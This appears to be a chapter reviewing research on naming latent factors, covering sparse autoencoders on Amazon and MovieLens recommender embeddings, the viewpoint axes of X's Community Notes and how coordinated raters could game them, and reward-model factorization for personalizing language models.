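A latent factor gives every user some positive or negative number. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, start from the idea that each person has only a few habits from a long list. The researchers, who work at Amazon, call these habits behavioural modes, and their examples include dog lovers and new parents. A user who is 0.7 dog lover and 0.3 new parent makes 70% of purchases in the first mode and 30% in the second. If p_k(z) is the chance that someone acting in mode k buys product z, the user's chance of buying it is

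p_user(z) = w_1 p_1(z) + w_2 p_2(z) + …

The weights are non-negative, sum to one and are mostly zero.

Suppose a system computes a user's embedding u by averaging the vectors of the products the user bought. If d_k is the average vector of products bought in mode k, then on average

u ≈ w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + …

A sparse autoencoder describes an embedding in the same way. The directions don't have to be perpendicular. For example, coffee connoisseurs and home baristas buy many of the same things, so their directions will be close together. The equation is only an approximation for recommenders built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Kozaczuk and colleagues test it by experiment.

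The weights sum to one, as in Lee and colleagues' personalised rewards, where that rule alone did not fix the axes. Here, many weights are also exactly zero, which gives an algorithm a better chance of finding the right axes.

### A test with 75 known modes

Nobody knows the true modes of real customers, so Kozaczuk and colleagues created synthetic ones. They had a language model write descriptions of 75 modes, from drone pilot to tea lover, and gave each of 100,000 users between two and six of them. Another language model wrote the purchase histories, typically about 55 orders long, with 5 to 20% of orders unrelated to the user's modes. The researchers embedded the product names, averaged the embeddings for each user, and projected the averages to between 16 and 128 dimensions. They also trained SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence, on the same histories and took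 256-dimensional user embeddings from it.

They then compared an SAE with 300 features against older methods. FastICA looks for directions along which users' coordinates are as independent as possible, which is similar to the idea behind varimax. K-means divides the users into clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions. A mode counts as recovered if some direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the mode's true direction. Alignment measures how closely a method's estimates of each user's weights match the true weights. Even a linear predictor fitted to the true weights reached an alignment of only 0.78 on the transformer embeddings.

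| Method | Modes recovered, averaged products | Modes recovered, transformer | Alignment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 100% | 97% (73 of 75) | 0.58 |
| FastICA | 95% | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means | 79% | 52% | 0.45 |
| PCA | at most 9% | 0% | 0.25 |

The first column gives the SAE, FastICA and K-means results that Kozaczuk and colleagues compare with the transformer. The figure for principal component analysis (PCA) is its best result at any projected size.

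PCA did badly because its components have to be perpendicular and the modes are not. It could mix even perpendicular modes if they were about equally common, like action and romance in the film example. An analyst who named the principal components of these embeddings would be labeling blends of habits.

The SAE's lead is less uniform than it appears in the table. K-means recovered as many modes in 16 dimensions, and FastICA had better alignment than the SAE on averaged product embeddings of 48 dimensions or more. Counting recovered modes also favours methods that return more directions. When the researchers gave K-means 512 clusters instead of 75, it recovered more modes than the SAE in embeddings of up to 48 dimensions, though its estimates of users' weights did not improve as much. Other researchers compare SAEs with random directions for a similar reason.

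FastICA also had the purest individual directions. For each mode, the researchers found the feature that best identified users with that mode, then checked what share of the feature's top-ranked users had it. The average was 75% for FastICA and 53% for the SAE. Kozaczuk and colleagues explain that FastICA assumes the modes are independent, and they had generated the data that way. New parents probably differ from other people in many other habits, so this advantage may not carry over to real shoppers.

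An SAE with four features per mode can also split one mode among several features. One feature might respond to dog lovers who cook and another to dog lovers who garden, and neither would track "dog lover" well. The sparsity penalty can favour this, because finer features can describe a population with less total activation. On the 128-dimensional embeddings, the median correlation between a feature and its best-matching mode was about 0.35. Merging features whose directions had a cosine above 0.45 raised it to about 0.70. On the transformer embeddings, merging raised the median from 0.28 to 0.54, still below FastICA's 0.62.

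Merging is harder to justify when the modes are unknown. Two similar features could be halves of one habit or two habits that resemble each other, like those of the coffee connoisseur and the home barista. Kozaczuk and colleagues accept that one can always merge two modes or divide one, so the right number is 75 only because they wrote a list of 75. On real data, they merged no features and chose settings that kept the directions nearly perpendicular. The test supports SAEs as a way to find sparse habits if people have them, but it can't establish that real people have them, because the test population was built from sparse habits.

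### Finding real people by description

Kozaczuk and colleagues studied 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 real US customers. They counted purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month periods, compressed the counts to 128 dimensions, and trained an SAE with 512 features, of which about 23 were active at a time. For each feature, they gave a language model ten periods with strong activations and ten random ones, and it proposed a name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers". To test the names, they wrote descriptions of groups such as gardeners. A second language model chose the features whose names fitted each description, and the system ranked customers by their activations on those features.

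They measured success by lift, which is a group's share of the top places in a ranking divided by its share of all customers. For a group of 200 customers, they counted the top 200 places, and a random ranking scores 1. Six tasks used purchases before 2021 to predict who would later buy in categories such as pet supplies or baby products. The SAE averaged a lift of 1.93, against 1.86 for FastICA, 1.85 for K-means and 1.39 for a baseline that compared the description with the names of the categories each customer had bought. Because the embeddings come from category counts, these tasks mainly show that features with names like "gardener" can be used to identify people who keep buying garden products.

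Two other tasks used a survey in which customers reported becoming a parent or moving house in 2021. The SAE's average lift on these tasks was 5.30, compared with 4.75 for FastICA and 4.29 for K-means. About 21.5% of the customers had moved, so no method could exceed a lift of 4.65 on that task. The SAE's lift for new parents must then have been at least 5.95, so new parents made up at least 31% of the top-ranked customers, although they were about 5% of all customers. This is better evidence for the names, because the survey data was not used in any part of the system. However, the result could come from recent purchases of nappies rather than an understanding of parenthood. A company could use the same kind of search to look for sensitive traits. The researchers left out divorces and job changes because too few customers reported them or because they did not show up in the categories people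 bought.

The names depended somewhat on the model that wrote them. When the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B renamed the features from one training run, its names resembled the originals, but the SAE's lead over FastICA on life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. Llama gave nearly every name a confidence of about 92%, so its confidence scores were useless for identifying bad names.

The film results were closer. Kozaczuk and colleagues trained two transformer recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec, on a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 users and searched for 32 audiences, such as fans of Quentin Tarantino or of the French New Wave. On SASRec's embeddings, the lift was 2.53 for the SAE and 2.16 for K-means, a difference that was not statistically significant. On BERT4Rec's embeddings, K-means was slightly ahead, at 2.41 to 2.38. The SAE had better coverage, giving some score to about 98% of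 the people it should have found, compared with 81–85% for K-means.

The correct answers in this test came from film titles, since a user counted as a fan after watching at least three films with titles from a list. The language model that named the features worked from summaries of users' viewing histories, so a method could do well by matching titles. Some of the lists were also crude. The rule accepted any title containing a listed string of letters, so *Ran*, on the list for Japanese samurai films, would also match *Dr. Strangelove*. This probably helps explain why 1,724 users counted as fans of classic samurai films and only 47 as fans of the French New Wave.

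Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore repeated the search with 14 self-reported user groups based on age, gender and occupation. The system had not used these labels at any stage. The SAE's lift was 2.00 and 2.06 on the two recommenders, against 1.28 for the baseline that used only titles. K-means also beat that baseline. Title matching therefore cannot explain all of the result, but the signal was weak, with the SAE's AUC at 0.58 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Demographic groups are also an indirect check on a name like "1990s action", since many people outside any one group like those films.

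The researchers also used features to describe an audience. For people who had watched the *Jurassic Park* films, the five most distinctive K-means features were all about comedy. The five SAE features covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction, which Kozaczuk and colleagues count as distinct concepts. But the full names of these SAE features overlap, since all five mention the 1990s and four describe films of low or B-movie quality. They describe other films that the same people watched, and don't show what those people enjoyed about the dinosaur films.

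### Film genres and women's clothes

In all these user embeddings, the SAE reconstructs one set of vectors. In a matrix factorization, recommendations depend on the product of user and item vectors, so a small error in either can reorder someone's list. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, add this consideration to the training of the SAE. They feed the reconstructed vectors back through the recommender, which stays fixed, and minimise

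α × (error in the vectors) + β × (error in the predicted user–item scores)

together with a sparsity penalty. Setting β to zero gave a poor match to the original recommendations. Raising it improved the match with diminishing returns, and at high values the features became less sparse.

Arviv and colleagues used two recommenders, a matrix factorization and a small neural network, on MovieLens films and on musicians from the music service Last.FM. GPT-4.5 named each feature from the items that activated it most strongly. They then checked what share of the top 10, 20 and 50 items had the named genre in the dataset's records. For the matrix factorization, the share was 100% at all three cutoffs for the comedy, horror and science fiction features. The share fell from 80% of the top 10 to 52% of the top 50 for the crime film feature, and from 100% to 56% for the country music feature.

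These checks use genre records that were not part of the training data, so they are stronger evidence than visually inspecting a plot. But they cover only the extreme end of each feature, since 50 films are little more than 1% of the catalogue, and the feature's name was based on that same end. The percentages also aren't adjusted for how common each genre is. A feature that picks out only comedies is less remarkable than one that picks out only westerns, because westerns are rarer.

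The two recommenders had features for many of the same genres, but not all. The neural network had no feature for action or adventure films in general, although it had one for 1990s action films. Only the neural network had a feature for 1980s comedies. Both recommenders learned from the same ratings, so a missing feature reflects the model rather than whether viewers care about the genre.

Arviv and colleagues also edited features. When they increased one genre's feature in Bob Dylan's vector, Dylan rose into the top 30 recommendations of people who listened mostly to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. Some movement was inevitable, because raising an item's coordinate helps it with users who score highly on that coordinate. Which listeners the edit reached is evidence that the genre label describes an audience, but not that metal fans would enjoy Dylan.

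In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) tried an intervention in clothing recommendation. They factorized purchases from Amazon's fashion catalogue into 20 factors and trained a Matryoshka SAE with 50 features on the item vectors. This kind of SAE learns to reconstruct each item from the first five features alone, then from the first ten, and so on, which should make early features general and later ones specific. Claude Opus 4.5 named each feature from the titles and categories of the 25 items that activated it most strongly.

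Features 0 to 21 received broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which describes almost everything in a fashion catalogue. Later features received narrower labels, which Alfasi and colleagues take as evidence of a hierarchy. But they instructed the model to add a specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. If the model labelled the features in order, that instruction alone would make the later labels narrower.

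Six features had labels related to women's clothing. Alfasi and colleagues multiplied these features by 1.5 or by 0.5 and compared the top 50 recommendations for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations before the change, 54% after amplification and 52% after suppression, a difference of about half an item per list in each direction. About 97% of each list stayed the same. Stronger amplification, up to sixteenfold, raised the share further.

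Suppressing the six features reduced recommendations of bras, lingerie and flat shoes and increased those of jeans and athletic clothing. The direction of this shift fits the label, but the shift is small, and changing six other features by the same amounts would show whether it is specific to these. Alfasi and colleagues call the six features a gender-sensitive axis but conclude that they encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing. This distinction would matter to an auditor, because removing the features would remove some products from the lists, but the model could still infer a customer's gender from everything else.

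### A coherence score from the same space

Alfasi and colleagues also score each feature's coherence without using its label. If a_i is the strength of the feature on item i, the score averages the cosines between pairs of items, weighted by strength:

coherence = Σ a_i a_j cos(q_i, q_j) / Σ a_i a_j

The score is partly circular because the vectors q_i are also the SAE's input. Items on which a feature is strong tend to lean in the same direction in that space, so they will usually have higher cosines with one another than random items do, even if that direction has no meaning. Alfasi and colleagues, like Arviv and colleagues, also tuned their SAE to maximise a coherence score, so a good score partly reflects the tuning.

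A feature can score low even when its items have an obvious label. The strongest items in one of the six women's clothing features clearly belonged together as women's apparel, but the feature scored 0.076, in a range from about 0.075 to 0.201, because the items were spread widely through the embedding space. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the score measures geometric closeness and that a full assessment would also need to measure whether the items are related in meaning. Category records, surveys and human judgements are better evidence for a feature's name because they come from outside the embedding space.

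### Popularity and heavy use

Some features track popularity rather than a kind of taste. In both datasets, Arviv and colleagues found a feature that was strongest on the most popular items. In the neural network trained on films, the ten films that scored highest on this feature had an average popularity rank in the top 1.04% of the catalogue. A person who looked at those ten films might well name the feature after their common genre or era instead.

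Theory gives a reason to expect popularity near the top of the list of factors. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) considers the leading singular vector of a recommender's table of scores, which is roughly its first principal component without centring. If item popularity follows a power law with exponent α above 2, the cosine between this vector and the list of item popularities is at least

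√[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)]

where ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …. For α = 3 the cosine is at least 0.89, so the leading direction is almost entirely popularity. An exponent of 3 is very steep, however. The most popular item would account for 83% of all interactions, while the top 1% of MovieLens films together receive 8.7% of the ratings. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) drops the power law and identifies conditions for any distribution of popularity. Koren and colleagues' ratings model reduces the problem by giving each film its own average before the factors come in, but systems that learn from purchases or clicks often have no such term.

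How much a user watches is the counterpart of how popular a film is. Kozaczuk and colleagues found that some features were strong for people who had seen many films of every sort. Such a feature helps find fans of nearly anything, because heavy viewers have seen three films from most lists. To detect these features, the researchers compared the users for whom each feature was strongest with other users who had watched as many films. If no genre or era was more common in the first group, they renamed the feature "heavy-watcher engagement axis". Without this comparison, a language model shown only heavy viewers' histories could easily have mistaken heavy viewing for a taste.

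### Whether a factor can give a reason

Most of the factor names that hold up when checked in these studies refer to a genre, an era, a product category or an amount of activity. Such names don't explain why someone likes something. Two people can have the same value on a horror feature when one enjoys being frightened and the other watches with friends, and none of these studies asked users why they liked anything. Training a model to recommend accurately doesn't favour clearer axes either. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) reproduced five recommenders on four datasets and found that models that kept different properties on separate factors were easier to interpret but did not necessarily recommend better.

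Datta and colleagues come closest to testing whether explanations match users' reasons, because they simulated users whose reasons they knew. Each user gave a film three stars, plus one if it had a particular attribute and minus one if it had another. The team trained a recommender and its shadow model on these ratings. To explain a recommendation, they replaced one film attribute at a time with a value drawn at random from the catalogue and recorded how much the predicted rating changed on average. Their score divides the influence of the user's two true attributes by that of the two most influential attributes, so it is 1 when the explanation is right.

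With three types of user, the true profile scored 0.75 on average. A false profile that shared one attribute with it scored 0.51, and one that shared none scored 0. With ten types of user, the true profile scored only 0.22, barely above the 0.19 for the false profile that shared one attribute. Adding factors helped somewhat. With eight types of user, going from three factors to eight raised the score from 0.26 to 0.40. Real users have many more than ten combinations of tastes, and their reasons are not limited to attributes in a database. For one real user's recommendation of *Lake Placid*, a film about a giant crocodile, the most influential attribute was a keyword for cancer.

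When Datta and colleagues built a factorization by hand that encoded the simulated preferences directly, the same method recovered the users' reasons perfectly. They suggest that some of the errors arose because the recommender had not learned the rule behind the ratings, even when a factorization could express it. An analyst who described such a recommender's factors accurately would still get the users' reasons wrong.

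## The disagreement axes of Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses almost the same model as Koren and colleagues' film recommender. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a rule known as bridging. The system infers who usually disagrees from the ratings alone, using a single latent factor that X interprets as viewpoint. If the factor measured something else, such as a taste for blunt wording, X would be publishing notes that people who like blunt wording and people who dislike it agree are helpful.

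### How ratings decide what X publishes

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core model, which Meta also uses. It codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts user u's rating of note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

As in the film recommender, μ is the overall level of the ratings and i_u is the rater's leniency. The note intercept, i_n, is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n are one number each, and their product reflects how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's.

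A film recommender uses the whole prediction to decide what to show each user. Community Notes makes one decision for everybody. At this stage it ignores the product of the rater's and note's factors, and publishes the note if its intercept is above a threshold, typically 0.40. Selvam and colleagues picture this as the line that best fits a plot of the note's ratings against the raters' factors. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height where the rater's factor is zero, minus the baseline μ + i_u, is the note intercept.

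Suppose the baseline is 0.3 for everyone and ten people rate a note. Nine of them have a factor of 0.8 and find the note helpful, while the tenth has a factor of −0.8 and doesn't. The average rating is 0.9, but the line rises from 0 at a factor of −0.8 to 1 at 0.8, so it passes through 0.5 at a factor of 0. The note intercept is therefore only 0.2, and X doesn't publish the note. Extra votes from the majority's side can't make up for the missing support from the other side. If the tenth person had also found the note helpful, the line would be flat at 1 and the intercept would be 0.7. (The penalties on large values would pull these numbers a little towards zero.)

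Nothing in the formula refers to politics. The factor is whichever single number best explains why people rate the same notes differently after accounting for leniency. According to X's documentation, the company uses one factor to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, add that extra factors might capture writing style, tone or humour, and the system would then reward agreement across divisions that don't matter. They argue that one factor works well because the main disagreement is typically political.

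### Where the neutral point lies

With a single factor there is nothing to rotate, and reversing its sign leaves the note intercepts alone. Moving its zero point does change them. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show that one can subtract any number γ from every rater's factor and make up for it in the note intercepts:

(f_u − γ) f_n + (i_n + γ f_n) = f_u f_n + i_n

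In their example, note A leans left (−1) and has a quality, or intercept, of 0.8, while note B leans right (+1) and has an intercept of 0.6. Three people, at −0.5, 0 and 2, rate both notes. If the neutral point moves from 0 to 1, the raters are at −1.5, −1 and 1, note A's intercept falls to −0.2, and note B's rises to 1.6. All six ratings stay the same, but note B now ranks above note A.

The penalties on large values determine which of these solutions the fitting procedure returns. Gamba and colleagues prove, for an idealised case in which a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning, that the procedure puts the neutral point somewhere between true neutrality and the average rater. In their simulations it was about halfway when the penalties were equal and the average rater wasn't extreme. A factor can therefore be correctly labelled "left–right" and still have its neutral point in the wrong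 place. If most volunteers lean right, right-leaning notes will get higher scores than they should. Real ratings don't show who is truly neutral, so nobody can measure the size of this effect from them alone. Gamba and colleagues suggest fixing the neutral point with outside information, such as notes that experts have already judged.

### Outside evidence that the factor is political

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared the factor with political positions estimated without using any ratings. They fitted X's model to 133 million ratings of 1.45 million notes. X doesn't reveal which accounts belong to the raters, so they instead estimated the politics of the people whose posts the notes were about, based on which members of parliament those people followed. They then used a survey of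 experts on political parties to convert these estimates into positions on a left–right scale.

In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. Members of Congress are an easy case because their politics are clear, but the pattern also held across American accounts with known positions, where the post author's left–right position predicted the sign of the note's factor with an AUC of 0.822 (chance is 0.5). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found a correlation of 0.744 between the political bias of news outlets and the factors of the volunteers who cited them, which suggests that the left–right label fits raters as well as notes.

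They repeated the comparison in 13 countries, using the direction that best explained which politicians people followed. The AUC averaged 0.808 and ranged from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. The factor therefore tends to follow each country's main political divide, but that divide isn't always just left against right. In Japan and Brazil, the factor was also related to hostility towards elites and institutions. The meanings of "left" and "right" also vary. The party survey bases them mostly on economic questions, and Polish accounts whose profiles sounded left-wing came out to the right of those that sounded right-wing. Poland's Law and Justice party, for example, is known as right-wing but supports several left-leaning economic policies.

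This is stronger support than the Netflix factors had, because the political positions came from a separate source and could have contradicted the factor's name. The factor may still capture some disagreements poorly or not at all.

### Testing for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, looked for such disagreements by giving each rater and each note two factors. They fitted this model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people, from X's data release of 14 June 2026. The ratings don't determine how the two axes are rotated, so they chose the rotation in which the notes varied most along the first axis.

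Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether extra factors describe anything real by hiding 2% of the ratings, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. The table gives the root mean squared error on the scale from 0 to 1. X keeps only its newest release online, and the June data disappeared before the test with three factors was complete, so they ran the full comparison on a smaller July release with 55.7 million ratings.

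| Factors | Error, July data | Error, June data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | 0.3759 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.2936 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.2784 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | not completed |

On the July data, the second factor reduces the error by 0.0185, or 6%, about a quarter of the first factor's reduction. Across five random choices of hidden ratings, the second factor's reduction ranges from 0.015 to 0.030. The third factor reduces the error by only 0.0008, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether it reflects a real third axis or overfitting.

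They needed this test because a second axis can look important when it describes nothing. As a control, they shuffled the rating values among all the rater-note pairs. Each rater still had ratings on the same notes, but those ratings no longer reflected anyone's viewpoint. When they fitted two factors to the shuffled data, the second axis accounted for 50% of the variance in the notes' positions, because noise has no preferred direction and the fitted positions spread out equally along both axes. In the real June data, the second axis accounted for only 42.6%.

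Prediction error, unlike variance, did distinguish the real data from the shuffled ratings. On the shuffled ratings, the model with two factors had an error 0.0002 higher than the model with none. Variance is just as misleading about the third axis. With three factors, the variance in the July data split 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%, which suggests three axes of similar importance, but the third hardly improves prediction.

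The extra factor might still have reflected a note's topic rather than a rater's viewpoint. To test this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes about COVID and vaccines or about Ukraine and Russia, and estimated raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics, including guns, climate and elections. They kept those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

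| Missing topic | Error, no factors | Error, one factor | Error, two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

The second factor helped more than the first on both topics. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled its values among the raters, the shuffled factor made the predictions slightly worse, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more numbers to adjust. It also can't be explained by some notes being more controversial than others, because the model had to predict which people would like which notes. Together with the hidden ratings, these results are good evidence that people on Community Notes differ in at least two lasting ways.

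### The case for calling it trust in institutions

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The evidence for this interpretation is much weaker than the evidence that the axis exists. They sorted notes into ten topics by keyword and calculated each topic's average position on the axis. Ukraine and COVID were furthest from zero, at −0.195 and −0.194, while cryptocurrency and immigration were closest, at −0.024 and −0.025. They suggest that people who argue about COVID or Ukraine disagree partly about whether to believe official and scientific sources, whereas arguments about immigration are more purely partisan.

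The rest of the order fits less well. Climate is a standard example of a dispute over scientific consensus, but its average was only −0.086, slightly closer to zero than the −0.091 for Israel and Gaza. All ten averages were negative, so no topic marks the opposite end of the axis. The keywords were mostly English and matched only 21% of the notes.

An average also hides the differences between notes on the same topic. Notes about immigration, elections and guns differed mainly along the first axis, but those about Ukraine and Gaza spread about as widely along the second axis as along the first. Naming the second axis after foreign wars might fit this pattern, but it wouldn't explain the position of COVID.

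Andreou and Sirivianos offer two further arguments. One is that people tend to write notes close to their own position on the second axis, with a correlation of 0.358. But almost any lasting difference in viewpoint would produce such a correlation, whatever its subject. The other is Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that X's single factor partly follows hostility towards elites in some countries, which could happen if that factor were a compressed mixture of politics and institutional trust. This evidence is indirect, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti never fitted a second factor.

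The successful predictions about COVID and Ukraine may not have come from the axis named trust. Andreou and Sirivianos rotated the positions learned from the other eight topics in the same way as before, then compared them with the positions from the full data. The leading axes had a correlation of 0.63. The second axis from the eight topics had a correlation of 0.26 with the trust axis and −0.26 with the left–right axis, so it shares about 7% of its variance with each. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the smaller dataset was noisier and that its two axes were nearly equal in size, which makes their rotation hard to determine. The test shows that the two-dimensional space carries over to new topics, but it doesn't identify any direction in that space as trust.

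Other traits may also explain the second axis. Among people with at least 50 ratings, position on it has a correlation of −0.23 with leniency and 0.26 with the square of the left–right position, so it may partly separate generous raters from strict ones, or political extremes from the centre. Together, these two measures account for 9.6% of its variance. The groups into which X sorts raters by region, country or language account for 7.1%, compared with 3.9% for the left–right axis. None of these explains most of the second axis, but Andreou and Sirivianos had no measure of raters' trust in institutions for comparison, and they describe the axis's name as their own interpretation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's estimates of hostility towards elites would allow a direct test. If the name is right, those estimates should predict a note's position on the second axis better than its position on the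 first.

### What a single axis leaves out

A note's position on the second axis is related to whether X publishes it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos selected the 20% that divided people least on the left–right axis and sorted them into five groups by distance from zero on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group closest to zero and 11.7% of those in the furthest group. The minimum matters because notes far from zero attract fewer ratings, and X needs enough ratings to publish a note. Without it, the published share falls from 45.8% in the closest group to 2.7% in the furthest.

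The note intercepts of these groups fall by about the same amount in both models, from 0.793 to 0.581 with one factor and from 0.801 to 0.563 with two. (Neither set is on the same scale as X's threshold of 0.40.) If X added a second factor and still published notes according to their intercepts, it would withhold these notes as well. So X's single factor may not be what keeps them from the public, and some of them may be less helpful.

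However, the single factor doesn't show why the score is low. In the one-factor model, a typical note far out on the second axis looks like one that people of all political views find rather unhelpful. The two-factor model shows that people at one end of the second axis find it helpful and people at the other end don't. X could use this information to make its present rule stricter, by requiring agreement across both axes, or more permissive, by accepting agreement across either one. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open, and the ratings don't determine which option X should choose.

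Bridging is deliberate on the left–right axis, but it has a similar drawback there, because an accurate note can still divide people too much for X to publish it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X published 6.9% of notes about the 2024 US presidential election, compared with 14.7% of all American notes in the same period. The figure was 39% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation.

### A lesson from legislative votes

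Political scientists have long used similar models to place legislators on a few axes according to their votes. In the US Congress, one left–right axis explains most votes. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) shows why politicians' preferences may still have more than one important dimension, although many researchers have concluded otherwise from the votes.

Aldrich and colleagues simulated legislatures of 101 members from two parties, each holding 525 votes. They gave the members preferences on one to 20 issues and varied how far apart the parties were. When the parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, a standard method found only one or two dimensions, however many there really were. Members of the same party still differed, but the larger differences between the parties hid this. Aldrich and colleagues conclude that the main axis may represent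 whatever divides the parties at the time, without having any ideological content. Civil rights and abortion, for instance, became part of it only later, and they suggest that the parties' positions may have changed more than the way people connect these issues.

The same could be true of Community Notes. Political posts account for 76.6% of the ratings in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, and volunteers choose which notes to rate. A disagreement that seldom comes up in those notes, or that always coincides with party loyalty, won't produce an axis of its own. Predicting hidden ratings doesn't remove this problem, because they come from the same partisan arguments as the rest. The two axes are therefore best read as a minimum. Aldrich and colleagues found that analysing each party separately gives a better idea of the true number of axes, and researchers could do the same with Community Notes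 raters from one political camp. The left–right axis is suited to separating the camps because raters with at least 50 ratings form two clusters along it, whereas they form a continuous gradient along the second axis.

A better test would not necessarily find more axes in every political dataset. In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) hid individual votes and survey answers, much as Andreou and Sirivianos hid ratings. For the US Senate of 2005 to 2007, a single axis predicted nearly 90% of the hidden votes, about 20 percentage points more than a model with no axes, and further axes added little. For a 2012 survey of the American public, one axis raised accuracy from about 62% to 69%, and more axes didn't help. Marble and Tyler contrast this with Netflix ratings, where earlier work could use 30 to 60 factors before overfitting.

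Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of axes people share from how much those axes explain, and the survey illustrates the difference. The public's answers had one common axis, but most of the basic model's errors remained unpredictable because people also had reasons of their own. An accurate name for the axis would do little to explain why a particular person gave a particular answer. The survey, with 2,054 people and 28 questions, also has far less power to reveal a modest second axis than tens of millions of ratings.

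### Accounts that imitate a viewpoint

The model estimates a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, and raters can choose those ratings to influence the estimate. Selvam and colleagues show in simulations that a coordinated group could build rating histories that make its accounts look politically diverse, then use them all to support the same note. The model would count this as agreement between opponents. Using past data from X, they estimate that fewer than ten such ratings could push as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median intercepts over the threshold. So "left–right" can be an accurate name for the factor even if some of the accounts it places on the left belong to people without left-wing views.

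The estimate applies to the core model without X's other safeguards, which include checks for accounts that often rate the same notes. Selvam and colleagues also helped X introduce a new safeguard, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from volunteers and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. This makes an attack harder, because a group can't choose which of its accounts X asks for ratings.

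A simulation study, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), found that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear, and that ordinary rater bias could keep many helpful notes from being published. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose estimating each rater's quality so that raters no longer have equal influence over a note's score. This would make scores harder to manipulate, but the model would still have a single factor, so it would not capture any new kind of disagreement.

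## Factors and principal components of reward models

Researchers can factorize people's choices between language models' responses much as X factorizes ratings of notes. Each row of the table is still a person, but each column is a pair of responses to one prompt. An entry is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduced a method called PReF that starts from such a table, A. It uses singular value decomposition to write A as U S Vᵀ, where U has a row for each user, V has a row for each pair of responses, and S holds a list of strengths in decreasing order. PReF keeps only the largest few strengths and splits each one evenly between the two sides:

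user vectors = U S^½

pair vectors = V S^½

PReF then trains the network that computes the base rewards φ(x,y) so that the difference between two responses' base rewards matches the vector for that pair. Finally, it adjusts the network and the user vectors together to maximize the probability of the observed choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Starting from random vectors instead made the results vary much more between training runs.

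The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets offer. PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and about 1,500 people around the world, has no such overlap, so the researchers had a language model play 50 of these people for each pair.

### Names for the base rewards

PReF's base rewards, like film factors, are not uniquely determined, but the researchers proposed names for them using simulated users whose tastes they knew. Each user had two traits, taken from different pairs in a list of seven opposites such as formal or informal and verbose or concise, which gives 84 possible users. GPT-4o made each user's choices.

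The researchers then computed the principal components of the base rewards and showed GPT-4 the responses at both ends of each component. GPT-4 proposed labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which describe the components rather than the base rewards. The researchers concluded that they had recovered some of the original attributes.

This is only a partial test. Nobody checked whether the labels predicted where new responses would fall. GPT-4o had also written the responses to display the same seven attributes, so the two ends of almost any axis would probably differ in at least one of them.

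A trial with 28 volunteers provides better evidence that the base rewards are useful. PReF learned each person's weights from 15 choices, and the volunteers then preferred its personalised responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Since the base rewards came from the simulated users, this result shows that they carried over to real people. But it doesn't show whether the base rewards' labels are correct, because PReF doesn't use the labels to personalise responses.

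*LoRe* uses a simpler network. It takes 4,096-dimensional embeddings from an existing reward model, leaves that model unchanged, and learns one direction in the embedding space for each base reward. Each user's weights on the base rewards are non-negative and sum to one. The paper reports how accurately the system predicts choices, but it doesn't name the base rewards or test what they mean.

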